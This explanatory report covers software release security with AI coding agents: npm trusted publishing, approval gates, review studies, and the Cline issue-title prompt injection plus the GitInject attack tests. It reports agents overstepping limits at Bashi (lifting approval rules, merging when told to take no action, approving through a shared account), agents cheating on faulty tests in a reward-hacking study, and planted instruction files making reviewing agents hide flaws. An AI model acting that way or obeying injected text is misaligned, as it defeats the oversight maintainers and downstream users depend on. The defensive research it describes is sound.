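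npm does have a check that works regardless of how a project has configured GitHub, which is to hold a release at the registry until a maintainer confirms it there.

### The npm matching flaw of October 2026

Everything so far holds only if the registry has identified the right repository. In October 2026 the company Bloom Security disclosed that npm could identify the wrong one.

A GitHub repository's full name consists of its owner's name and its own. If an owner or repository is renamed or deleted, someone else may later be able to register the old name. GitHub therefore gives every owner and every repository a permanent number. GitHub (2023) announced the addition of these numbers to its identity tokens in January of that year, two and a half years before npm's trusted publishing became available. PyPI stores the owner's number when a maintainer registers a publisher, and rejects a token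 that has the right name but the wrong number.

npm ignored the numbers and compared the names, so whoever acquired an abandoned name could publish the package that still trusted it. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports that Bloom confirmed this on a package of its own and counted more than 1,500 others that were exposed, with over a million downloads a month between them. The count comes from Bloom and not from GitHub. Bloom says it includes only names that were really available, because GitHub permanently retires the names of some heavily copied repositories.

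According to The Hacker News, the flaw affected only publishers that had never released a version, because npm began to recognise the permanent identity after the first successful release. The exposed packages were therefore those whose maintainers had set up trusted publishing, perhaps while still releasing with a key, and had then moved or deleted the repository. npm doesn't verify a configuration when a maintainer saves it, so maintainers saw no sign of a problem with an unused one.

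GitHub told Zorz that it had learned of the problem through its bug bounty programme and had shipped fixes. Since 2 October 2026, a new configuration expires unless it is used to publish successfully within 48 hours. When that happens, npm ties the configuration to the repository's permanent identity. Pointing the configuration at a different repository starts a new 48-hour period, but ordinary edits don't.

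This appears to close the case that Bloom found, which depended on unused configurations remaining valid indefinitely. GitHub says more cautiously that the change "limits the risk" of trusting a name that changes ownership. A new configuration still has no confirmed identity until its first release. Zorz also points out that GitHub did not say whether npm retroactively tied older configurations to permanent identities. If The Hacker News is right about the first release, most older configurations should have been safe already. Nobody knows whether anyone exploited the flaw before the fix.

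The mistake is hard to excuse as obscure, because GitHub (2026) had explained in April 2026 that a recycled repository name could give its new owner access to the previous owner's cloud accounts. It had also announced a new token format to prevent this for repositories created after 18 June. Bloom reported the npm version of the problem on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. According to Bloom, GitHub stopped replying after 8 July, despite six further messages. The fix came almost four months after the report.

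PyPI has a similar gap on a smaller scale. For projects on GitLab, another code-hosting site, it checks only the name of the user or group, and its documentation warns that a re-created account with the same name would still match. Registries must write a separate check for every CI platform they support because each platform puts different fields in its tokens. In guidance for registries, Larson tells them not to rely on the few fields that all platforms share and adds that trusted publishers "are not a panacea".

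### Which thefts end, and which risks move

Malware commonly steals upload keys from a repository's secrets, and the thief can still sell them six months later. A project that adopts trusted publishing and disables its old keys has no such key to steal. The security firm Intel 471 reviewed ten months of supply chain attacks up to June 2026 and expects stricter registries to make the theft of long-lived keys less reliable, according to Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Attackers Are Targeting AI Coding Tools* (2026).

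The same review found that some attackers adapted in June by abusing the trust relationship between GitHub and npm, which let them publish without a long-lived key. Malicious code inside a running job can also steal the temporary credentials. In the attack on the TanStack libraries, it took an identity token out of a release job and published with it (SLSA, 2026), although npm's documentation had stated in 2025 that these credentials "cannot be extracted or reused". PyPI's documentation warns, more accurately, that anyone who intercepts an identity token can use it to obtain upload credentials until it expires. The few minutes before expiry are enough for a program that is ready to upload.

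Trusted publishing also does not protect a maintainer who can still publish by hand. In March 2026 attackers deceived the lead maintainer of axios, a JavaScript library, and used the credentials they obtained to publish manually. Adventures in Nodeland's *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026) cites the case as a reason to distrust the name "trusted publishing". That complaint seems fair, but it is weaker as a criticism of the design, because a registry that accepted releases only from the workflow would have refused the manual upload. The attackers might then have tried the maintainer's GitHub account instead.

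Trusted publishing shifts more or less risk to the repository depending on how the project published releases before. If quaydate's publishing job used to read a stored key, switching has almost no downside, because it removes the key and gives collaborators no new power.

Suppose instead that Ines used to publish from her laptop, entering a two-factor code each time. GoRails describes releasing without a two-factor login as an advantage of trusted publishing, and for a busy maintainer it is. But only Ines could enter the code. Once she automates the release, her two friends with write access can publish quaydate too, even if neither has ever had a PyPI account, and so can a coding agent with permission to push tags. PyPI might still list Ines as the only owner, even though three people and an agent could each cause a release.

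This second kind of project will probably become more common. Coding agents are most useful when they can finish a task without waiting for someone to type a code, and npm's January 2027 deadline gives maintainers another reason to automate publishing.

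## Human approval between an agent's commit and a release

An automated release no longer waits for a maintainer to type a code, but a project can put people back into the process inside the repository. GitHub offers five places to do so, listed here in the order a change usually reaches them:

- Approval before CI runs holds the test jobs until somebody with write access allows them. It protects the tokens and secrets those jobs can use.
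- Required reviews block a merge until an account other than the author's approves the pull request. A project can insist on approval from particular people, called code owners, or from someone other than whoever pushed last.
- Branch protection applies such conditions to the main branch, so that nobody can push to it directly and a change has to pass chosen tests first.
- Tag protection limits who may create the tags that start a release.
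- Approval before the publishing job holds the upload until a listed person agrees.

Each gate covers only its own step. The attacker who published under Red Hat's name did not have to change the protected main branch, because the release could start from somewhere else. Most of these gates are also off until a project turns them on, and Ines has not turned on any of the last four.

### GitHub's rules for its own agent

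Copilot cloud agent can push only to branches set aside for it, so its work must go through a pull request. Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com* adds that the agent responds only to people with write access.

According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the rule that people can't approve work they requested matters only in repositories that require approvals. There, it stops someone like Ines from requesting a change and then satisfying a two-person rule by approving it herself. A project like quaydate doesn't require approvals, so Ines can merge Copilot's work however little of it she has read.

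Since 13 March 2026, GitHub has let administrators skip the human approval required before CI jobs run on Copilot's code. GitHub warns in its documentation that unreviewed code written by Copilot may then gain write access to the repository or access its secrets. Where approval is still required, GitHub asks reviewers to check changes to workflow files especially carefully. The risk of skipping approval depends on what the jobs can access. If quaydate's tests run with a read-only token and no secrets, the risk is small. If a repository's test job can read a publishing key, the approval step may be the only time a person looks at the agent's code before it runs with access to that key.

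The second change affects the merge. By default, the agent's work is already reviewed by Copilot code review, a separate GitHub product that comments on pull requests. Since 1 September 2026, administrators have been able to let its approval count towards the number of approvals a repository requires. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* says that the option is off by default, that enterprises and organisations can forbid it, and that a repository can restrict it to chosen file paths. A new commit cancels Copilot's approval, as it would a person's. A cautious project could let Copilot approve changes to documentation and require human approval for everything else.

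Five days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own cloud agent. GitHub's announcement of the approval option does not rule out Copilot approving its own work. A project that wants to prevent this should check its settings rather than assume the rule about requesters covers it.

Anthropic's Claude also works as a hosted agent inside GitHub repositories. GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) announced in June that code from Claude and OpenAI's Codex would get the same automatic scans as Copilot's, which look for vulnerabilities, risky new dependencies and leaked secrets. These scans don't require a person to approve the code. GitHub's documentation and Manji's *Who Approved This?* (2026) both describe the rule about requesters as applying to Copilot, GitHub's own agent, so a project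 using Claude can't assume the rule covers it.

Anthropic has been stricter than GitHub about who approves changes. Manji reports that Anthropic's review agents comment on nearly every pull request inside the company but do not approve them. However, its engineers say they review the intent of a change instead of each line, and the company merges more than 30,000 changes a day. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), the team said that Claude Tag, the company's Slack agent, lands 65 percent of the team's product engineering pull requests.

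### Agents that borrow a person's account

All of Copilot's special rules depend on GitHub being able to identify Copilot's work. The hosted agent has signed its commits since April 2026 (GitHub, *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*, 2026). When an agent on Ines's laptop uses her login, GitHub applies no branch limit and no wait for CI, and there is no requester whose approval it could exclude. Her agent can also approve her friends' pull requests, and GitHub will record the approvals as hers.

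Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers, was preparing for an audit and planned to show that somebody other than the author had approved every change. Its technical lead, Manji, was running many Claude Code sessions through one GitHub account, and some of them reviewed colleagues' work and submitted the approvals. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, the team merged 263 pull requests into the main branch, excluding a bot's routine dependency updates. Every one had a valid approval and a passing test. In 71 cases (27 percent), the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account, though GitHub recorded it as one person approving another's work. Of those 71 changes, 57 also carried markers showing that an agent had worked on the code.

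Manji writes that in some of the 71 cases the approval relayed a decision Manji had already made, and in others the agent decided, but nobody recorded which was which. A person may not have read the changes in all of the other 192 merges either, because one engineer has agents read changes and draft reviews, then checks their findings. This evidence comes from one small company and from the person who ran the agents. But GitHub identifies reviewers by their accounts, so any team that shares logins with agents has the same problem.

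The borrowed account had administrative rights, so the agents could also change the approval requirement itself. On 25 September a session lifted the rule that bound administrators, and the session and its helpers merged nine pull requests before restoring the rule. Four days later a script suspended the approval requirement, merged one pull request and restored the requirement ten seconds later. Later suspensions were part of a recorded emergency change, so the agents were not simply out of control. In August, however, an agent explicitly told to research and take no action had merged two pull requests. In September and October the team wrote down 45 standing corrections for its agents. Only three were fully enforced by a technical mechanism, and 35 were just text.

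Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, letting only people change protection settings, and requiring approval from a code owner, with only people listed as code owners. Agents must be left off that list because the GitHub permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it submit reviews. Bashi had not made these changes three days after the study ended. The changes would fail if a developer kept letting an agent use their personal login, which is probably how most agent-assisted commits in critical packages are made.

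Developers may have a reason not to disclose their use of agents. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compares 27,842 pull requests from undisclosed agents with 10,779 from disclosed agents and 199,343 from people. Maintainers merged 87.4 percent of the undisclosed agents' pull requests, 76.3 percent of the disclosed agents' and 78.9 percent of people's. Differences between projects explain much of that gap. Within the same repository, maintainers merged undisclosed agents' work 4 percentage points less often than people's, and disclosed agents' work 10.4 points less often. Disclosing an agent seems to make a merge less likely, although the two groups of agent pull requests may also differ in other ways.

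### Where a person last sees the change

The gates combine into quite different arrangements. In all four below, an agent writes the code.

| Setting | Who approves the merge | How the release starts | Where a person last sees the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full human review | Someone who did not request the work | A person approves the publishing job | Just before publication |
| Human review, automatic release | Someone who did not request the work | The merge or a tag starts it | In the pull request |
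| Agent review, human release | A review agent | A person approves the publishing job | Just before publication, perhaps without reading the code |
| Agent review, automatic release | A review agent | The merge or a tag starts it | When assigning the task, before the code exists |

Human approval of the publishing job is a weak substitute for review of each pull request. Quaydate might collect thirty changes between releases, and the approver would have to judge them all at once, usually while users wait for the new version. Approval is still useful because the approver can stop a release nobody expected.

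Turning on Copilot's approvals moves a project towards the lower half of the table. That setting alone doesn't move it to the bottom, because Copilot's agent can't merge its own pull request. A team whose agents use personal accounts may already be at the bottom, even though all its changes are recorded as reviewed by humans.

### How closely people look

The table shows where a person can see a change, but that person may not look. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. They found no recorded review for 61.4 percent and only agents' reviews for another 22.6 percent. People visibly took part in 15.9 percent. A maintainer can read a change and merge it without commenting, so these figures understate human attention by an unknown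 amount.

Figures on human review of agents' code also need a comparison with human-written code, which many projects don't review carefully either. In repositories that received both kinds, Duma and colleagues found visible human participation in 30.1 percent of agents' pull requests and 30.8 percent of people's. But about a quarter of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix something, compared with 1.6 percent of their comments on human work. Counting comments can therefore overstate how much people examined the code, because the count includes comments that supervise the agent.

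Maintainers may have become more careful since those pull requests. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed projects over a longer period. The share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14 percent in early 2026, roughly the level for human-written code. But in 40.1 percent of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human work was 21.5 percent. Agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's depending on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author, and Agarwal and colleagues consider both choices defensible. For a security gate, the stricter choice of counting the developer as the author seems right, and GitHub does so in its rule about requesters.

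Individual reviewers seem to approve more and comment less as they get used to agents. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests during 2025, 11,429 reviews in all. The approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over those months, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. The agents may have improved, which would make more approvals reasonable, but the study didn't directly measure code quality. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found the same pattern after controlling for date and size of change. It also found that the median line comment by a person was 11 words long,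 which leaves little room for detailed criticism.

Merge rates are easier to measure than reviewers' attention, but they are weak evidence of it. Maintainers merged 71.5 percent of the same 33,596 pull requests. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports rates of 82.6 percent for OpenAI's Codex, 53.8 percent for Cognition's Devin, and 43.0 percent for Copilot. Half of the decisions on Codex's pull requests took less than an hour. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) suggests that Codex may get easier tasks, so a quick merge doesn't necessarily mean the review was careless.

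*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that maintainers merged 79 percent of agents' changes to CI and 74 percent of their changes to build files, but only 64 percent of their bug fixes. The CI changes may have been simpler, but they can also alter which jobs run, what permissions those jobs have and what goes into a package, so reviewers would ideally be more hesitant to approve them.

Careful reading has limits too. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and found that the odds of a later confirmed fix were 1.62 times those for human merges in the same repositories. At the time of merging, the agent pull requests that would need a fix looked almost the same as the rest. Reviewers know they are missing information. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman, Alam and colleagues, respondents wanted a limited scope,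 a reason grounded in the project, testing beyond the automatic checks, and someone accountable for the code after the merge.

### When the reviewer is also an agent

When people can't read every change, an AI reviewer that doesn't tire is attractive. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, Copilot already performs more than one in five code reviews on the platform. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) measured a median wait for the first AI review of 4.7 minutes when the same product wrote and reviewed the code, and 1.2 minutes when the products differed. In 278,790 review conversations, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found 30.6 percent fewer rounds of discussion when an agent began the review than when people reviewed people's code. Discussions could be shorter because the agents' comments were clearer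 or because everybody ignored them.

Automation is also consistent, which can prevent mistakes or repeat them. Bashi's approval script always checked that the tests had passed on the exact version it was approving, a step a busy person might skip. But the company's merge script once read the wrong status and recorded four merges as passing when three had failed their tests and the fourth hadn't been tested yet.

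Evidence on defects is more mixed. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) found that 45.2 percent of 281 pull requests merged when only review agents had commented, compared with 68.4 percent of 1,176 with only human reviewers. This doesn't prove that the agents reviewed badly, because maintainers may have ignored work they didn't want, leaving an agent as the only commenter, and a good reviewer should sometimes stop a merge. The noise in the agents' comments is more telling. In 60.2 percent of the abandoned agent-reviewed pull requests, fewer than a third of the comments raised an important problem, by a method based partly on keywords. Those reviewers were 2025 products. On 30 November 2026 GitHub announced a version that combines several independent AI reviewers to find more bugs with fewer false alarms, according to Releasebot's *GitHub Release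 Notes* (2026).

The independence of AI reviewers is a separate question from their quality. Two people who approve a change can make the same mistake, but they bring different experience to it, whereas two agents may share a model, a set of instructions or a vendor. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found 248,641 agent-written pull requests with at least one AI review, and in 208,145 of them the product that wrote the code had also reviewed it. For Copilot's pull requests the share was 95.7 percent. Products can run on several models, so this doesn't establish that a model reviewed its own code each time.

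Research on agents that can see one another's work gives a further reason for doubt. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that only code breaking the stated rules could pass. Agents could report the test instead of cheating. Across 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, those that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In the main team experiment, 94 percent did.

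Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats went on to cheat themselves, although the record marked nearly all of the cheats as rejected. The result supports using automated review to catch known violations, but it also suggests that rejected code can still influence later agents. That code can stay in the pull request history, where the next agent may read it.

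Vaid didn't test whether a reviewer becomes more lenient after seeing accepted cheats, which is what a project relying on agent approval would most want to know. Models also varied widely, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Using a reviewer from a different vendor is therefore a sensible precaution, but nobody has shown that it makes the review as independent as one by a second person. People who rely on agents also lose some independence because, as Manji observes, someone who only validates an agent's findings may miss what the agent missed.

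### Approvals that outlast what was approved

Even a careful, independent approval covers a particular version of the code, which can change afterwards. GitHub can handle the simple case by cancelling an approval when somebody adds a commit. At Bashi it did this 106 times in less than three weeks, on a quarter of the pull requests, but only on protected branches. On 14 October an agent merged seven pull requests into one another's working branches in 58 seconds, and six of the approvals were for versions that no longer matched. The main branch remained protected, because the combined change still needed a new approval to enter it.

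GitHub also doesn't support conditional approvals. One of Bashi's engineers approved two pull requests on the condition that somebody fix a misleading figure first. GitHub counted these as ordinary approvals, and both pull requests were merged without the fix.

A less obvious gap appears when the approved file stays the same but the files it relies on change. Quaydate's publishing workflow calls a build script, which reads a configuration file, and the script and configuration determine what goes into the package. If Ines approves the workflow and her tools later confirm that it hasn't changed, the package could still be different. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, measured how often this happens in ordinary development. In 20 public repositories, 542 commits changed a file that an automated run reads, and 296 of them (54.6 percent) left the main file untouched. Three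 repositories supplied most of the 296, so the exact share is uncertain. In the five repositories where the files controlled building and publishing packages, the share was 46 of 81.

Permissions can change in the same way. In a local copy of one public project, Hossen edited a secondary file to give a deployment write access to storage it could previously only read. In a copy of another, an edit reduced the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero. Both edits passed a check on the approved file. Rules that require human review only when particular files change have the same weakness. If Ines let Copilot approve everything except workflow files, she would also need to exclude the scripts and configuration those workflows use.

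Asking an agent to list the relevant files isn't reliable enough. Hossen had Codex and Claude Code do this, and their lists included all the necessary files in 59 of 62 runs. But 16 runs on a single deployment produced five different lists, and in two of those runs the agent omitted every file that determined what the deployment would create.

The reliable solution is to approve one commit and run exactly that commit, since a commit specifies the contents of every file in the repository. A release triggered by a tag can work this way if the job builds the tagged commit and not the latest version of the branch at the time of approval. Standing permissions, such as a rule that lets an agent run a deployment command at any time, don't refer to a single commit. Tying them to the full set of files would require asking a person for approval again after about one commit in ten.

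## Outside text that takes over agents with repository access

Approval gates help only after an agent has produced a change for somebody to approve. An agent that can run commands on a machine with credentials can do harm earlier, while it is still reading outside text. In early 2026 an attacker appears to have used the title of a GitHub issue to steal the key used to publish an unauthorised release of the coding agent Cline, without needing anyone to merge the attacker's code.

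### Why models follow text they should only read

Suppose Ines sets up an agent to sort quaydate's issues. It reads each new issue, labels it as a bug or a question, and posts a reply. The agent therefore reads text from strangers while running on a machine that holds credentials. Isbarov and colleagues say such an agent has what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. If any one is missing, a stranger who fools the agent gains much less.

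Most software keeps instructions separate from data. Quaydate's test job, for example, would treat an issue title as text to store or print, whatever it contained. Careless programming can break that separation, but programmers know how to fix it.

A language model receives the operator's instructions, the stranger's issue and the output of its tools as one sequence of text, with no equivalent separation. Markers identify where each part came from, and vendors train their models to give the operator's part priority. But this priority is a learned tendency that nothing enforces, so an attacker can keep trying new wordings until one works.

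An agent can't simply ignore instructions in outside text, because a good bug report is full of them. If it ignored steps such as setting the date to 29 February and running the parser on a certain sentence, it couldn't reproduce the bug. Ines wants the agent to follow the instructions that help her and refuse the rest, so it has to judge a stranger's motives from a few lines of text.

### How Cline's issue-sorting agent led to its release keys

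Cline is an open-source tool that people use as a code editor extension or from the command line. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow that ran Anthropic's Claude whenever somebody opened an issue. Khan (2026) explains in *Clinejection* that they wanted an automatic first response to save themselves work.

Cline had turned off the Claude Code Action's usual check for write access, which made sense because people who report bugs rarely have it. The workflow copied the issue's title directly into the agent's instructions and let the agent run shell commands and edit files, though sorting issues requires neither. Khan, a security researcher, tested a planted instruction in a copy of the repository, and Claude followed it every time.

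Cline did properly limit the agent's GitHub token, which could read the code and write to issues but could not push a commit or create a tag. The only secret the agent could access directly was the API key billed for its use of Claude.

The cache made that restriction much less useful. CI jobs often save downloaded libraries in a cache so that later jobs can start faster. On GitHub, jobs that run on a repository's main branch share one cache, and any of them can write to it, even if its workflow never mentions caching. Cline's issue-sorting job shared this cache with the job that published Cline's nightly releases, which are automatic test versions. An attacker who controlled the first job could therefore leave altered libraries for the second to run. GitHub doesn't let jobs overwrite saved entries, but Khan found that a November 2025 change to how GitHub discards old entries had made this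 protection much easier to get around.

The nightly job had the keys for publishing nightly versions, and those keys could also publish production releases. The two editor extension stores Cline used, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, tie a key to the publisher rather than to a single product. npm can tie a key to a single package, but Cline used the same package name for its nightly and production versions.

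Cline's production release workflow didn't use the cache, and Cline told Khan that production releases needed a maintainer's approval. But the approval step was part of that workflow, so it could not stop somebody with a stolen key from publishing without using it.

To fix the main weaknesses, Khan recommended removing the agent's shell and editing access, keeping the cache out of jobs that hold release keys, and publishing nightly versions under a separate name with separate keys. Any one of these changes would have interrupted this chain or limited what the attacker got from it. Khan called the workflow changes minor.

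### The report, the wrong key and the release

Khan reported the problem to Cline on 1 January 2026 by email and through GitHub's private reporting channel. Khan wrote again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February but received only a ticket number, so Khan published the findings on 9 February. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the company removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys.

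The next day Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working keys for Cline's npm and OpenVSX accounts, and passed this on to Cline. Cline replied on 11 February that it had revoked every publishing key and that its audit had found no unauthorised releases. The audit may well have been right, but the exposed npm key was still active because Cline had deleted a different one when replacing it. Cline had then checked npm's page for the whole organisation, which showed no active keys because it didn't list the exposed one.

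Somebody used that key to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and marked the bad one as deprecated at 11:30, about eight hours after it appeared. Cline later wrote to Khan that "we should have investigated that more carefully".

Version 2.3.0 was the ordinary Cline program with an added installation step that put OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents, on the user's machine without asking. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, a count that includes any made by automated jobs. According to The Hacker News (2026), Microsoft's threat analysts saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. The attack did not affect Cline's editor extension, which has millions of installations, although the same chain could have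 exposed the extension's keys.

Security companies disagreed about how serious this was. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, rated the impact low and compared the release to a prank. Likhith called OpenClaw particularly dangerous to install because it can run commands, read credentials and keep running in the background after Cline is removed. But Plate found that the bad release installed OpenClaw without installing or starting its background service, so Likhith's worst case required a further step by the user or an attacker. Likhith also cited a critical vulnerability in OpenClaw, but its developers had fixed it in January, and the release fetched the newest version.

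Plate's rating seems right for this release, but it is a poor guide to the value of the stolen key, which would have worked just as well to publish a program that collected passwords.

### When the attack happened and who carried it out

In the usual account, the attack came after the disclosure. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan described it publicly. If so, the case would be an argument against publishing details of unfixed flaws.

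The release came eight days after the disclosure, but the intrusion seems to have begun before the disclosure. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. Somebody had opened it on Cline's repository on 28 January, twelve days before the disclosure, and its title contained a prompt injection modelled on Khan's tests. Khan had run those tests in a copy of the repository, and confirmed to Bargury that the copy had been public until recently. Khan had also noticed odd failures in Cline's nightly release job between 31 January and 3 February, with traces typical of an open-source cache-poisoning tool that Khan had released earlier. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* quotes Khan as denying any overt testing on Cline's own repository.

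If Bargury is right, the attacker didn't get the idea from Khan's article, but probably got it from the public test copy. Cline's failure to answer anyone for five weeks then looks much more harmful, because the attacker arrived during that time.

SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* points out that nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker took the key, and Khan called the issue-sorting agent only the most obvious way in. Bargury dates the theft to the minute somebody opened the issue, which can't be quite right if the attack followed Khan's chain, because the attacker would have had to wait for the nightly job. No published evidence shows that the person who opened the issue in January also used the key in February.

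Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug bounty hunter, someone who looks for flaws for rewards. The same account had tried a different attack on a test repository of the software company New Relic a day earlier, and the payload in Cline's package was harmless. That is plausible, but a researcher could have demonstrated the flaw without installing software on strangers' computers.

The sources also differ on when Cline adopted trusted publishing. Cline's advisory, carried by OSV (2026), describes it as a change made after the attack, but Plate and Likhith conclude from npm's records that Cline already used it and had left the old key active. Cline also removed the agents that read issues and pull requests, stopped using the cache in publishing jobs, and promised to answer security reports promptly. It told Khan that any future agent of this kind would have stricter limits on its privileges.

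### Testing agents on live repositories

Cline's setup was unusually open, but Anthropic's published example workflow for sorting issues also let anyone start the agent and didn't restrict its tools. Isbarov and colleagues tested that workflow and built GitInject, a framework that runs real workflows on GitHub, to find out how such setups behave under attack.

For each run, GitInject creates a new repository, installs a vendor's workflow in it, submits a pull request or issue containing the attack, and lets GitHub start the agent as usual. It then checks the result and deletes the repository. Wherever possible, it looks for evidence in the repository, such as a credential in a public comment, rather than relying on the agent's account. When an attack's success depended on a review missing a planted flaw, another model judged the review and the researchers read every verdict.

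They tried eleven attacks on five workflows from four vendors: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, whose agent can also run in CI. Not every attack applied to every workflow, so they tested 23 combinations, of which 15 succeeded. Each combination gave the same result in all five runs.

The most effective attacks used the files of standing instructions that coding agents look for in a repository, where a project explains things like how to run its tests. An outsider can add such a file to a pull request. When the CI job fetched the pull request for review, the agent loaded the outsider's file as if the project's owner had written it, before looking at the proposed change. Seven of the nine models followed harmful instructions that arrived this way, while six of the nine refused every attempt to steal data or sway a review through the text of a pull request or issue.

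In one of these attacks, the pull request contained a subtle security flaw and an instruction file with directions for the reviewing agent to ignore that kind of problem. Claude left the flaw out of its review, but found it when the file was absent. This attack requires no stolen credential or shell command, and the maintainers of a project that counts an agent's approval towards a merge would see no sign that anything was wrong.

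Training models to refuse suspicious requests doesn't fully solve this, because the agent's software presents the file as a trusted instruction. Isbarov and colleagues argue that a model then cannot distinguish the outsider's file from one the owner wrote. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, each the newest model tested from its vendor, did resist. Google's newest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, complied with both attacks of this kind. The researchers consider their evidence too limited to establish a trend, and vendors have since released newer models than any of the nine tested.

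The finding that every vendor's agent was open to at least one high-severity attack needs some qualification:

- The researchers changed one setting in Google's workflow to an option that Google documents with a security warning, because otherwise GitHub withholds the project's secrets from outsiders' pull requests.
- Apart from running up the bill, the only attack that worked on Cline's agent got it to reveal the owner's private repositories, and the researchers tried it only with GPT-4o mini, a small and old model.
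- Five runs are few. An attack that failed all five times could still work in up to 43 percent of attempts, by the study's own calculation.

Anthropic's issue-sorting workflow resisted both issue attacks with all three Claude models, whereas in the Cline case Claude complied in all of Khan's tests. But the attempt to steal a token used a fairly direct request for the credential, and a model that refuses such a request may still comply with a subtler one.

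The attack that comes closest to the release path is one the researchers left out of their count. It targeted an agent that repairs failing tests, using text planted in the test output. In all five runs the agent moved a release tag to an unreviewed commit, so anyone whose software relied on that tag would have received that code. But the attack worked only when the pull request came from the repository owner's account. When an outsider tried it, GitHub never started the workflow, because of a rule about what information GitHub passes between workflows. That rule wasn't written to stop prompt injection, and it would not stop a contributor with push access or someone using a contributor's account.

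### What simulations missed

Researchers usually test prompt injection in simulations, where a program imitates the agent's tools and returns invented results. Isbarov and colleagues compared three well-known simulators with live runs on 69 combinations of attack, model and task. Fourteen of these combinations succeeded on GitHub. AgentDojo missed 10 of them, and InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all 14.

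The simulators lacked the files and credentials that a real runner has. In a simulation, an agent could obey a request to find a token but find none, and the simulator would record a failed attack even though the same action on a real runner produced a working credential. Of the 55 attacks that failed live, AgentDojo wrongly predicted success for 8, which GitHub's or the vendor's restrictions stopped.

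Overall accuracy is misleading here. The two simulators that detected nothing agreed with the live results 79.7 percent of the time, compared with 73.9 percent for AgentDojo, because most attacks fail. None of the three was designed for CI, and a simulator that modelled the runner properly might do better. Until one exists, a vendor's good score on a benchmark like these is weak evidence that its agent is safe in somebody's repository.

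### Defences and what they cost

The study then tested defences against the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. It measured how much each defence interfered with ordinary work by counting how many of five routine review tasks the agent could still complete.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) | Attacks that still worked (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Keep the repository token off the runner's disk | 5 | 6 |
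| Restrict the commands the agent can run | 4 | 5 |
| Remove Markdown text files before the agent starts | 4 | 3 |
| Run the agent only for trusted authors | 4 | 0 |
| Let the agent comment but not merge | 4 | 9 |
| Token, command and Markdown defences together | 4 | 2 |
| Those three plus trusted authors only | 3 | 0 |

Keeping the token off the disk had no drawbacks in these tests, and Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every project, whether or not it uses an agent. Restricting which commands the agent could run stopped the thefts that needed a shell but did not protect the integrity of reviews. It would still be an obvious first step for an agent like Cline's, which only had to sort issues.

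Most instruction files are written in Markdown, and removing Markdown files was effective, but it hides genuine documentation from the reviewer. It may also become less effective, because vendors keep adding other kinds of file that their agents will follow, and a project that blocks a fixed list will miss the new ones.

Restricting the agent to trusted authors got a perfect score partly because all nine attacks in the test came from outsiders. The filter works by refusing to serve strangers, but many projects install a review agent specifically to help with strangers' pull requests. The table shows no benefit from preventing the agent from merging. This restriction did stop the agent from merging anything by itself, but the agent could still leak a credential or write a misleading review.

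With the token, command and Markdown defences combined, two attacks remained. One used the text of a pull request to persuade the reviewer not to raise a problem. The other made the agent do expensive work, costing up to $1.11 for each hostile pull request, and a small project might not notice the expense until the bill arrived.

The study left out setups that require a maintainer to approve each run. Refusing a run stops all of these attacks because the agent never starts, but once the maintainer approves, the agent is as vulnerable as it would be without the approval step. Before approving a run, the maintainer therefore has to check for instructions aimed at the agent as well as for bad code, without the agent's help.

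### Planted files in a Microsoft repository

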